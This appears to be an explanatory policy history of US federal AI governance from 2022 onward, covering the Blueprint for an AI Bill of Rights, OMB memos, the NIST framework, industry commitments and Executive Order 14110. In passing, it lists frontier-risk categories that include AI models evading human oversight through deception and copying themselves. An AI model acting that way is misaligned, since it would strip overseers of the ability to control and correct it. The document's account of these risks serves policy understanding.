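# US federal AI policy between civil rights and frontier risk, 2022–2025

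## Two ideas of AI risk and the tools a president can use

Between 2022 and 2025 the US executive branch worked from two ideas of what makes artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous. One is that programs used to score people who apply for benefits, jobs or bail can produce wrong or unfair scores. The other is that the most capable AI models might help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, or might escape human control. Congress passed no general law on either danger, so the White House acted mostly through orders, memoranda and voluntary arrangements. When Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, what happened to each document depended partly on politics and partly on its legal force.

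### Who is harmed, by what, on what evidence, and who must act

Under the rights-based framing, AI policy should first protect people from harmful or discriminatory automated decisions, whatever the size of the system. Under the frontier-risk framing, it should first address severe dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, is a typical case in the rights-based framing. States use software to help decide who qualifies for care at home and how much of it they get. The people harmed are identifiable applicants. *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision Systems* (Machledt and Edwards, 2023) describes a screening tool that systematically failed to identify people with cerebral palsy as eligible because its coding instructions did not match the eligibility criteria.

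A simple system can fail in the same way. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) cites a risk score that the Department of Veterans Affairs runs on its patients. The score comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical technique much older than today's AI, so an official who looked only at large models would miss it.

Most of the evidence for this kind of harm comes from past events, some of them documented in court files. The National Health Law Program's *Comments on OMB Proposed AI Memo* (2023) cite a 2012 federal court ruling in North Carolina. The state had used an automated tool to set home care budgets, and cut those budgets without properly telling people why. The court found that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. In 2018 a court ordered North Carolina to stop its Medicaid eligibility system from automatically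 ending people's benefits when it should not have. The National Health Law Program is an advocacy group and picks cases that suit its argument, but the rulings are evidence regardless of who cites them. Physicians Practice's *AI malfunction highlights need for health care safeguards* (2024) covers a later finding by another federal judge that an automated system had illegally denied Medicaid and other benefits.

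Here, whoever uses the software to make decisions must act. A state agency can test the software on real cases, tell applicants that a program scored them, and let them appeal to a person.

Now take a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A company can use it to repair its own code, and an attacker can use the same skill to break into a hospital or a power grid. Nobody can name the victims in advance, and there could be a great many of them. The type of system is different too. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter reprints, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usable in many contexts, and able to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The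 order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to do these things, and models whose developers had added safeguards against them. The relevant evidence is therefore what a model is able to do, which testers can assess before anyone has been hurt. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, takes the same approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models the government should examine before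 release. The developer must act, because only the developer can hold a new model back, and so must whatever part of government is competent to test it.

Supporters of each framing can point to an obvious weakness in the other. Waiting for a record of injuries is too slow for a danger whose first instance could be a catastrophe, but officials who focus on capability can spend years on forecasts while an ordinary eligibility tool cuts off people's care. The two framings are compatible, and Executive Order 14110 contained both. One of its eight principles named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks, and another committed the administration to equity and civil rights in hiring, housing and healthcare. Its definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, also listed discriminatory outputs alongside the risks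 of misuse. The framings differ over which danger to address first when staff, money and legal authority are short.

### What each tool can bind

The weakest tool is the white paper, such as the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five principles for automated systems. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published it in October 2022. OSTP stated in a disclaimer that the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", that neither agencies nor the public have to comply with it, and that nobody can enforce it in court. It therefore created no legal duties for the next president to revoke.

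An executive order is a written directive from the president that binds federal agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). This limit matters most when a president wants to require something of private companies. Executive Order 14110 could demand reports from AI developers only by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information about industrial capacity for national defense.

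Executive orders do not expire when a president leaves office, but a new president can revoke them "without delay" and without consulting Congress or the courts. In an example from Richards, George H. W. Bush ordered in April 1992 that most federal contractors post a notice saying employees need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in January 2009.

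Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and technology, rank below executive orders. They bind agencies and usually contain the working detail that orders lack. Friedler and Selbst call the AI memos "intermediate instruments". The memos' requirements have to be specific enough for OMB to check, yet general enough to fit both a program that detects invasive bullfrogs and one that assesses suicide risk among veterans. This description of the memos' role is hard to fault, but the high opinion of them is partly an insider's, since Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to OMB's 2024 memo.

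An OMB memo on AI governs the government's own use of the technology and places no direct duty on private landlords or employers. One public commenter doubted that OMB could make even a federal agency stop using a system. In its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB cited two AI statutes and its older authority over federal information technology. Because the memo rested on those statutes as well as Executive Order 14110, revoking the order would not by itself remove the memo's legal basis. Commenters also wanted OMB to make budget approval depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance.

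An agency normally has to write a rule to bind all companies. It needs authority from Congress, and under the Administrative Procedure Act it must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. Companies can sue if it skips a step. Repealing a rule generally requires the same process, so both making and repealing rules are slow. Most of these requirements do not apply to the president personally. The Supreme Court has held that courts cannot review presidential actions directly under the act, although they can review what agencies do to carry out an order.

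A statute outlasts presidents because only a later statute can change it. Congress can also write an executive order into law, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and a president can then no longer revoke the order alone. Statutes may contain expiry dates, however, and the two that matter most for government AI have several.

### One order and two statutes

The oldest part of the federal framework for government use of AI dates from the first Trump administration. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), signed on December 3, set nine principles for civilian agencies. The first required them to obey the law and respect national values, and it named privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies were to use AI only where the benefits significantly outweighed the risks, to keep each system to the kind of task it had been trained for, and to protect it against attack. Experts and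 users had to be able to understand what a system did, and a person had to have defined responsibility for it. The last three principles required regular testing, openness toward Congress and the public, and audits of the agency's own safeguards.

OMB had 180 days to publish a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write. Each agency had to name a responsible official within 30 days and publish an annual inventory of its AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones. Within 120 days of finishing its inventory, the agency had to draw up a plan to fix or retire any use that did not fit the order, an early version of the comply-or-stop requirement that OMB later imposed. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. It gave the public no right to sue. Friedler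 and Selbst observe that neither Biden nor Trump rescinded it.

Congress followed on December 27, 2020 with the AI in Government Act. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section carry its text. The act required OMB to send every agency a memorandum that would:

- inform agency policies on buying and using AI, and identify which officials are responsible for it;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil rights, civil liberties, and economic and national security;
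- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact or bias against groups that federal law protects;
- provide a template for agency plans.

Within 180 days of the memo, each agency had to publish a plan for following it or a statement that the agency neither used AI nor expected to. OMB had to consult the public on a draft and update the final memo every two years for ten years. It had 270 days, until September 2021, to issue the final memo, but did so on March 28, 2024, two and a half years late.

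The Advancing American AI Act, enacted on December 23, 2022, when OMB had still not issued that memo, required OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 and the views of civil rights experts, among others, in writing its guidance. It also gave OMB a year to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties and settle who owns and secures the data. The act made the inventory of AI uses a statutory duty for five years, into early 2028, while the contract provisions lapse in December 2027. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole act.

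The 2022 act requires OMB only to "consider" the principles of the 2020 order, which supports a weaker reading than Friedler and Selbst's view that the act made those principles more binding. Neither statute expressly orders an agency to switch off a system that fails a test. OMB based its power to require this partly on a catch-all clause that lets its director address other concerns "to ensure appropriate use" of AI. Congress required a memo that addressed discrimination, and it required that plans and inventories be made public. It largely left each administration to decide how strict the memo should be.

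The order and the two statutes all deal with what agencies do with AI, and none sets a threshold of model size or capability. By the end of 2022, the rights-based framing therefore had some support in statute, at least for the government's own systems, while frontier-risk policy had to rely on laws written for other purposes.

### The NIST framework

Congress had also asked for guidance that anyone could use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, published it on January 26, 2023, according to the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and fits any sector. It divides risk management into four functions, which roughly mean assigning responsibility (govern), working out what could go wrong in a given setting (map), testing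 for it (measure) and dealing with what turns up (manage).

In NIST's framework, risk means the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. The chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its aims, but it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Where no law or industry standard sets a limit, the organization defines a reasonable one for itself.

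In its framework, NIST advises organizations to stop developing and deploying a system where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the risks are manageable. Each organization judges for itself whether its system has reached that point. Friedler and Selbst therefore overstate only slightly when they conclude that an organization with a high tolerance for risk could follow the framework and take few or no steps. The framework can serve either idea of AI risk, because it lets users choose which harms matter most. It is now under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

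### Main instruments, October 2022 to June 2026

The dates up to April 2025 come mostly from Friedler and Selbst, and those for 2026 from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 4, 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | White paper | OSTP proposes five principles for automated systems |
| December 23, 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Statute | Congress requires AI inventories and contract safeguards |
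| January 26, 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Voluntary framework | NIST offers a method for managing AI risk |
| July 21, 2023 | Company commitments | Voluntary pledge | Leading AI companies promise the White House to manage AI risks |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Biden addresses civil rights and frontier models together |
| March 28, 2024 | M-24-10 | OMB memo | OMB sets minimum practices for agency AI that affects rights or safety |
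| September 24, 2024 | M-24-18 | OMB memo | OMB applies those practices to AI that agencies buy |
| January 20, 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Executive order | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Executive order | Trump gives OMB 60 days to revise both memos |
| April 3, 2025 | M-25-21 and M-25-22 | OMB memos | OMB replaces the 2024 memos on AI use and purchasing |
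| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy plan | The White House orders changes to the NIST framework, among other tasks |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | Trump calls for voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities |
| June 5, 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Presidential memorandum | Trump directs security agencies to speed up their use of frontier models |

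## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. It contains five principles and a much longer technical companion on how to apply them. Together they detail what the rights-based approach would require of anyone who builds or uses an automated system. OMB later turned parts of the Blueprint into binding rules for federal agencies.

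### Origins

The ideas in the Blueprint predate the current interest in AI. In 2014 a coalition of civil rights and media justice groups published the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. According to The Leadership Conference, an alliance of more than 230 national organizations, the groups called on government and business to promote equal opportunity and equal justice in developing and using data-driven technology. Friedler and Selbst list fairness, personal control of information and protection from inaccurate data among the demands. The same year, the Obama White House reported that big data analytics could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in areas such as housing, credit and employment.

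In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated a pretrial risk score, a number meant to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It found racial bias in the score's incorrect predictions. A score can therefore look acceptable on average while its mistakes fall more heavily on one group. A second Obama White House report, also from 2016, looked at civil rights in credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice.

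Companies and governments then began to publish principles of their own. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 comparison of 84 such documents, more than half of which included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. OSTP's five principles roughly match that list, so the Blueprint's contribution was mostly the practical steps in its companion document.

OSTP announced the project in October 2021. *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quotes OSTP's call to "clarify the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect." A year of consultation followed, with six public panels, listening sessions and a formal request for information. OSTP published the Blueprint eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when chatbots did not yet dominate the debate about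 AI.

### Which systems it covered

OSTP used a two-part test. The Blueprint applied to automated systems that had the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access, which OSTP explained as follows:

- rights are civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including free speech, voting, and protection from discrimination and unlawful surveillance;
- opportunities include fair access to education, housing, credit and employment;
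- access means access to critical resources or services, such as healthcare, financial services and government benefits.

OSTP defined an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation, in whole or in part, for purposes such as determining outcomes, helping people make decisions or collecting data. The definition expressly included systems based on statistics but excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, that plays no part in a decision. OSTP said it chose this definition because technical definitions of AI change quickly and less sophisticated tools can cause the same harms.

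Neither part of the test depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computing power used. A regression that predicts from four numbers whether a tenant will miss the rent is in scope if a landlord uses it to turn people away, since it then affects access to housing. A much larger model that only sorts pictures of galaxies is out of scope.

In an appendix, OSTP listed examples of systems within the Blueprint's scope, including tenant screening, credit scoring, ankle monitors and software that matches signatures on ballots. It also listed traffic control and electrical grid controls, so the scope extends beyond unfair decisions about individuals. The list includes no general-purpose models, but one would be in scope if it were used to screen tenants.

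### The five principles, applied to a hiring filter

A retailer that receives 3,000 applications for 50 jobs might buy a program that scores each résumé by its similarity to those of past employees, and have a recruiter read only the 200 with the highest scores. The Blueprint covers this program because OSTP named hiring algorithms among its examples.

The first principle is that systems should be safe and effective. OSTP expected developers to consult experts and the people a system would affect, then test it in conditions close to real use. They should compare its performance with the existing procedure, even if that is a person doing the work, and be prepared not to deploy it. The retailer and its vendor would therefore have to find out whether the filter picks better employees than the retailer's recruiters did. They would also have to justify each item of data the filter uses, and a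 trait would not be relevant just because past employees shared it. After launch, they should keep checking the filter's predictions against actual outcomes, make someone senior enough responsible for deciding whether to withdraw it, and let independent evaluators examine it. OSTP's examples of failure include a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of hospitals had adopted. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and tired staff with false alarms.

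The second principle is protection from algorithmic discrimination, which OSTP defined as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavor people based on race, sex, age, disability or any other classification protected by law. By including impacts, OSTP covered disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. One of the companion's examples closely resembles the retailer's filter. A hiring tool trained on data from a company's mostly male workforce marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool didn't need data on applicants' sex because the word was a proxy, a piece of data that stands in for a protected trait.

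The vendor should look for such proxies and remove them, or at least keep them from carrying undue weight. The filter should be tested on different groups before launch and during use, with several measures of fairness. If it passed over women more often than men, the retailer should document the gap, justify any continued use, and compare alternative models to find the one with the least adverse impact. If the retailer could not reduce the gap enough, it should reconsider using a filter at all. OSTP wanted the results made public whenever possible, and acknowledged that some of these steps went further than anti-discrimination law clearly required.

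Under the third principle, data privacy, a system should collect only the data strictly necessary for its purpose. Requests for consent should be short and specific, and people should be able to see and correct the data an organization holds about them. OSTP set stricter expectations for "sensitive domains", which include employment, health, education, criminal justice and personal finance. The vendor could not sell the applicants' data or reuse their résumés for an unrelated product without telling them, and the retailer should audit the data for errors. The companion describes a former employee who alleged that she lost a job offer because a job verification company had supplied a false job title.

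The fourth principle is notice and explanation. OSTP observed that an applicant might not know whether a person rejected their résumé or an algorithm moved it to the bottom of the list. The retailer should announce in advance, in plain language, that it uses a filter, and name both itself and the vendor. With the rejection or soon after it, the applicant should get an explanation that accurately reflects the factors behind the score, rather than a stock letter about the high number of strong candidates.

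OSTP went further for systems in sensitive domains, saying they should use "fully-transparent models" that the people examining them can understand. Read literally, this would rule out using most large neural networks to screen job applicants, because even their developers cannot fully explain how they reach a result. The Blueprint covered models regardless of size, but a simple regression could have met this expectation much more easily.

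The fifth principle covers human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a person "where appropriate", and to appeal to a person when the system makes a mistake. An applicant could ask a recruiter to read the application without being penalized for asking. The recruiter would need training against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. If the recruiter overruled the filter, the retailer would have to update the decision throughout its systems and undo the effects of the old one. OSTP illustrated the need for this principle with the case of a patient whose hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She found the cause, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

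A retailer that did all this would have a much fairer filter, but it might cost more than the recruiters it replaced. OSTP partly allowed for this by saying that measures should be proportionate to the harm at stake. It gave less guidance on how to divide the work. It assigned monitoring for discrimination to whoever deploys the system, but addressed many other expectations to designers, developers and deployers together. An anonymous expert quoted in FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* said that the failure to distinguish a system's originators from the companies deploying it had serious implications for liability. In the retailer's case, it would be unclear whether the vendor or the retailer was responsible for a badly chosen proxy.

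### Legal status, policing and national security

A company could ignore the Blueprint because it was non-binding and, by its own terms, not US government policy. OSTP added in the disclaimer that the document did not change or interpret existing law or determine the US position in international negotiations. Following the Blueprint was not a legal defense either, since a company could adopt all five principles and still violate a statute.

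Existing law already required some of the Blueprint's protections. Federal law requires lenders, in certain cases, to give reasons for denying credit, and the Americans with Disabilities Act can apply to software that screens out disabled applicants. OSTP acknowledged that some of the additional protections would need new laws or policies.

The Blueprint's disclaimer also left agencies free to do anything the law allowed, including in policing, national security and intelligence. OSTP wrote that in police work, telling people about a system might be inappropriate or might need to be adjusted to protect sources and methods. For national security and defense, it pointed to separate principles that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had already adopted, and said the Blueprint could inform them "where feasible".

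This fits poorly with the rest of the document, in which OSTP drew many of its examples of harm from policing. One algorithm kept sending officers to neighborhoods they regularly visited, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it learned from earlier arrests and from its own predictions. Another system put people on a watch list for gun violence with no explanation.

Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* described the result as "carving out law enforcement" and called it a major missed opportunity. That is slightly too strong, since OSTP included predictive policing and facial recognition among the systems the Blueprint should cover. Upturn, a technology policy nonprofit that had helped develop the 2014 civil rights principles, was more accurate. It worried that the disclaimer seemed to give law enforcement and national security a "softer set of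 rules", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The exception had no immediate legal effect because the Blueprint was not binding, but it showed agencies that the White House was prepared to be flexible where an error can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Welcome and disappointment

Civil rights groups were mostly pleased. In The Leadership Conference's *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination* (2022), its president, Maya Wiley, commended the administration for a "major effort" but said the proposals' success would depend on implementation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urged the White House to use every means available, including enforcement and regulation, and opposed any exception for the police or national security. EPIC called the document a significant step but said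 the White House now had to build a framework for implementing the principles and ensure that federal systems met them.

The Blueprint's lack of force was plain from the first day. The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence 'Bill of Rights'* pointed out that the document set out no specific enforcement actions. Wired called it "toothless against Big Tech". In *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the CHRO Association, a group of human resources executives, described the word "blueprint" as a step back from the bill of rights the White House had originally called for.

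According to The Nexus of Privacy, the White House published a list of more than a dozen agency actions along with the Blueprint, including recommendations on AI in teaching and new policies for buying AI. These actions relied on powers that agencies already had. Those powers could be enough for the government's own systems, but they gave the White House little control over the software a private company uses to screen job applicants.

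### Objections from business

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected on the day of the Blueprint's publication. Its *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022) argued that the Blueprint defined automated systems so broadly that "basic computing" could face the same oversight as highly complex systems. The Chamber preferred voluntary, risk-based frameworks like the one NIST was developing.

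The definition of an automated system is very broad, but it is only half of the scope test. An office calendar meets the definition but would be out of scope unless it could meaningfully affect somebody's rights, opportunities or access. The Chamber would have had a better case against the word "meaningfully", which OSTP left to the reader's judgment. The evidence also counts against its complaint about simple technology, because simple tools have wrongly cut off people's benefits.

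Two weeks later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* (2022) raised four objections with Arati Prabhakar, OSTP's new director. It criticized the consultation as well as the definition, saying that OSTP's only formal request for information had been about biometrics, the use of physical traits to identify people. OSTP had consulted more widely than that suggests, and an executive of the technology industry group TechNet sat on one of its panels. But OSTP did not put a draft of the Blueprint through several rounds of public comment, as NIST did with its framework.

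The Chamber had a stronger objection to independent evaluation. OSTP wanted journalists, researchers and auditors to have "unfiltered access to the full system", and the Chamber replied that no concrete standards for auditing AI existed. Without them, two auditors could examine the same hiring filter and reach opposite conclusions, with no agreed way to tell who was right. OSTP itself had presented its expectations as a starting point for technical standards that others would have to write. The Chamber's remaining objection, that privacy and AI are separate issues, is less persuasive for a system like the hiring filter, whose scores depend entirely on personal data.

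### The dispute over NIST's framework

On January 19, 2023, according to ExecutiveGov, two House Republicans wrote to Prabhakar: Frank Lucas, chairman of the Science Committee, and James Comer, chairman of the Oversight Committee. NIST was a week away from publishing the final version of its framework, which Congress had ordered in 2020. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* quotes the chairmen's claim that the Blueprint conflicted with the framework "in numerous instances", including on how to define AI and what makes it trustworthy. OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards* (2023) quotes their concern that OSTP was sending "conflicting messages" to the public and to other countries.

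NIST's definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, while OSTP's covers nearly any use of computation that feeds into a decision. Nicole Foster, who worked on AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that the two documents "don't even define things the same way". She doubted that the difference had large consequences while both documents were non-binding, but said that definitions would matter in anything that created requirements or liability.

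At the launch of NIST's framework, Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint at OSTP, called the two documents complementary and said that NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint. Prabhakar later answered the chairmen in a letter that FedScoop obtained and described in *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* (August 2023). She wrote that the documents were "not contradictory" because the Blueprint did not define AI and dealt with the broader set of automated systems. She added that both documents provided for protecting intellectual property when outsiders examine a system.

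Prabhakar was right about the definition. A company can apply one document to its AI and the other to a wider group of systems without contradicting itself. The more important difference is who decides how much harm is acceptable. NIST let each organization set its own tolerance for risk, within the law. Under its framework, the retailer could measure the gap between men and women in its filter's results, judge it tolerable and keep using the filter, if that was legal. OSTP expected the retailer to justify the gap in writing, try to reduce it and reconsider the filter if it could not.

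Lucas was not satisfied, and told FedScoop that any discrepancy between NIST's guidance and other White House documents could confuse industry. In October 2023, he was still accusing the White House of issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" (Lucas, 2023, *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*).

### The push to make it binding

By the summer of 2023 the White House was drafting an executive order on AI, and civil rights groups saw a chance to give the principles the force they had lacked. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms* (2023) describes a letter that several organizations, including the Center for American Progress and the Center for Democracy & Technology, sent in early August. They asked President Biden to make the five principles the centerpiece of the order.

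The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded two weeks later with *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023). It cited OSTP's disclaimer to oppose the proposal, arguing that agencies should not implement the Blueprint as policy because the White House itself had defined it as a white paper. The Chamber suspected that this was already happening in federal purchasing, so it filed freedom of information requests with OSTP and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. It said that none of its six earlier requests about the Blueprint had received an adequate answer.

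## How frontier models entered federal policy in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered bail, benefits and tenant screening as well as biological weapons and self-copying software. The White House had kept its civil rights agenda and added another for the most capable models. Critics said the new agenda was displacing the civil rights agenda.

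### The February equity order

The White House's *Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), which Biden signed on February 16 as Executive Order 14091, was the first presidential order to address AI after ChatGPT's release. It was mainly about racial equity across the government and had nothing to do with chatbots. It required agencies to design, develop, buy and use AI and automated systems "in a manner that advances equity", as far as the law allowed. Biden defined equity as consistently fair and impartial treatment of everyone, including people from groups that have often been denied it.

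The order also defined algorithmic discrimination broadly enough to cover a program that only advises a caseworker. EPIC's *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity* pointed out that the definition came from the Blueprint. Four months after OSTP said that document had no legal force, part of it appeared in a directive that bound federal agencies.

The order required little of agencies that used software to decide who got benefits. They had to "consider opportunities" to consult their civil rights offices about AI and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. Biden set no test for the software to pass and did not say when an agency should switch it off. Twenty-three agencies had to form equity teams within 30 days and publish yearly equity plans, but the plans did not have to mention AI. The order placed no new duties on private companies.

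In late April, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division jointly promised to use existing laws to address harm from AI. Those laws still applied when a lender or employer left a decision to software.

### The May meeting with chief executives

By then the most capable models had become a separate political issue. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

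On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House (2023) account lists the four executives and ten officials, including the national security adviser and the domestic policy adviser, but nobody from a civil rights group. They discussed openness about AI systems, how to check that the systems were safe and effective, and protection against malicious attackers. Officials spoke of "current and potential risks" and asked the companies to act consistently with the Blueprint and NIST's framework.

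In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) warned that AI could dramatically increase threats to safety and security and could also infringe civil rights and privacy.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) describes several announcements made the same day. OMB would publish draft rules that summer for the government's own use of AI. Developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would let thousands of people test their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention, partly to see how well the models followed the Blueprint. OSTP's list of examples had included no general-purpose models, so this was a new use for the document. The White House also said that government cybersecurity experts were helping leading AI companies protect their models and networks.

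### What the companies promised

On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a set of voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight:

1. have insiders and outsiders try to find dangerous abilities and flaws in models (red-teaming);
2. share information on risks with governments and other companies;
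3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help users recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they affect fairness;
7. prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

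The first three commitments are mostly about frontier dangers. Stolen weights matter because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. For red-teaming, the companies agreed to give significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risk, "such as bias and discrimination". Only the seventh commitment is mainly about the harms that concerned OSTP in the Blueprint.

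The scope clause focused the document further on frontier models. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those existing models. The companies therefore did not have to test GPT-4 itself for bias. Whether a model had to be tested for discrimination depended on its power, which had been irrelevant under the Blueprint.

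The frontier commitments also had gaps. The companies promised to test their models and report the results, but not to hold back a model that did badly. They could leave dangerous findings out of public reports if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The commitment on model weights covered only unreleased ones, so companies remained free to publish their weights, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days earlier.

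The document also contained no penalties or deadlines. The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations. The administration secured them quickly, eleven weeks after the May meeting, but it let the companies judge their own compliance.

A second group of companies joined the voluntary commitments on September 12. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several of these companies mostly sold software, chips or data services, and the commitments about particular models required nothing new of them unless they built a model beyond the existing frontier.

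### The structure of Executive Order 14110

Biden's October order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), was much broader. It sets out eight principles in section 2 and addresses them in the same order in sections 4 to 11.

| Section | Principle | Example of a task | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | The Energy Department builds tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers | Mostly frontier-risk |
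| 5 | Innovation and competition | The State Department speeds up visas for AI experts | Neither |
| 6 | Support for workers | The Labor Department publishes good practices for employers that use AI | Partly rights-based |
| 7 | Equity and civil rights | The housing department issues guidance on tenant screening | Rights-based |
| 8 | Protection of consumers, patients, passengers and students | The health department sets up a program to record clinical errors caused by AI | Mostly rights-based |
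| 9 | Privacy | OMB reviews the personal data that agencies buy from brokers | Rights-based |
| 10 | Government use of AI | OMB sets minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety | Mostly rights-based |
| 11 | Leadership abroad | The State Department encourages allies to back voluntary commitments like the American ones | Both |

Section 4 contained the order's best-known provision, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, but much of the section covered other things. Regulators had to assess each year how AI might make power grids and other critical infrastructure easier to attack or more likely to fail. The Treasury had to advise banks on cybersecurity. OSTP had to write a framework for how companies that make DNA to order should screen their customers and the genetic sequences they request. Agencies that fund biology research would then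 require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed it. This screening takes place when a design is turned into a physical substance, and it applies whether or not the buyer used AI.

Agencies completed several of these tasks promptly. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which tracked the order line by line, the Treasury published its advice on March 27, 2024, a day early. OSTP issued the DNA framework on April 29, two days late. The Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on critical infrastructure, and its 22 members included people from the civil rights community.

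Section 7 addressed the kinds of cases that had led to the Blueprint, such as faulty programs cutting people's home care. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to publish a plan for states that automate benefits such as Medicaid. The plan was to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Agriculture Department had to write similar guidance for its own benefit programs, including how to audit the logic behind an individual decision.

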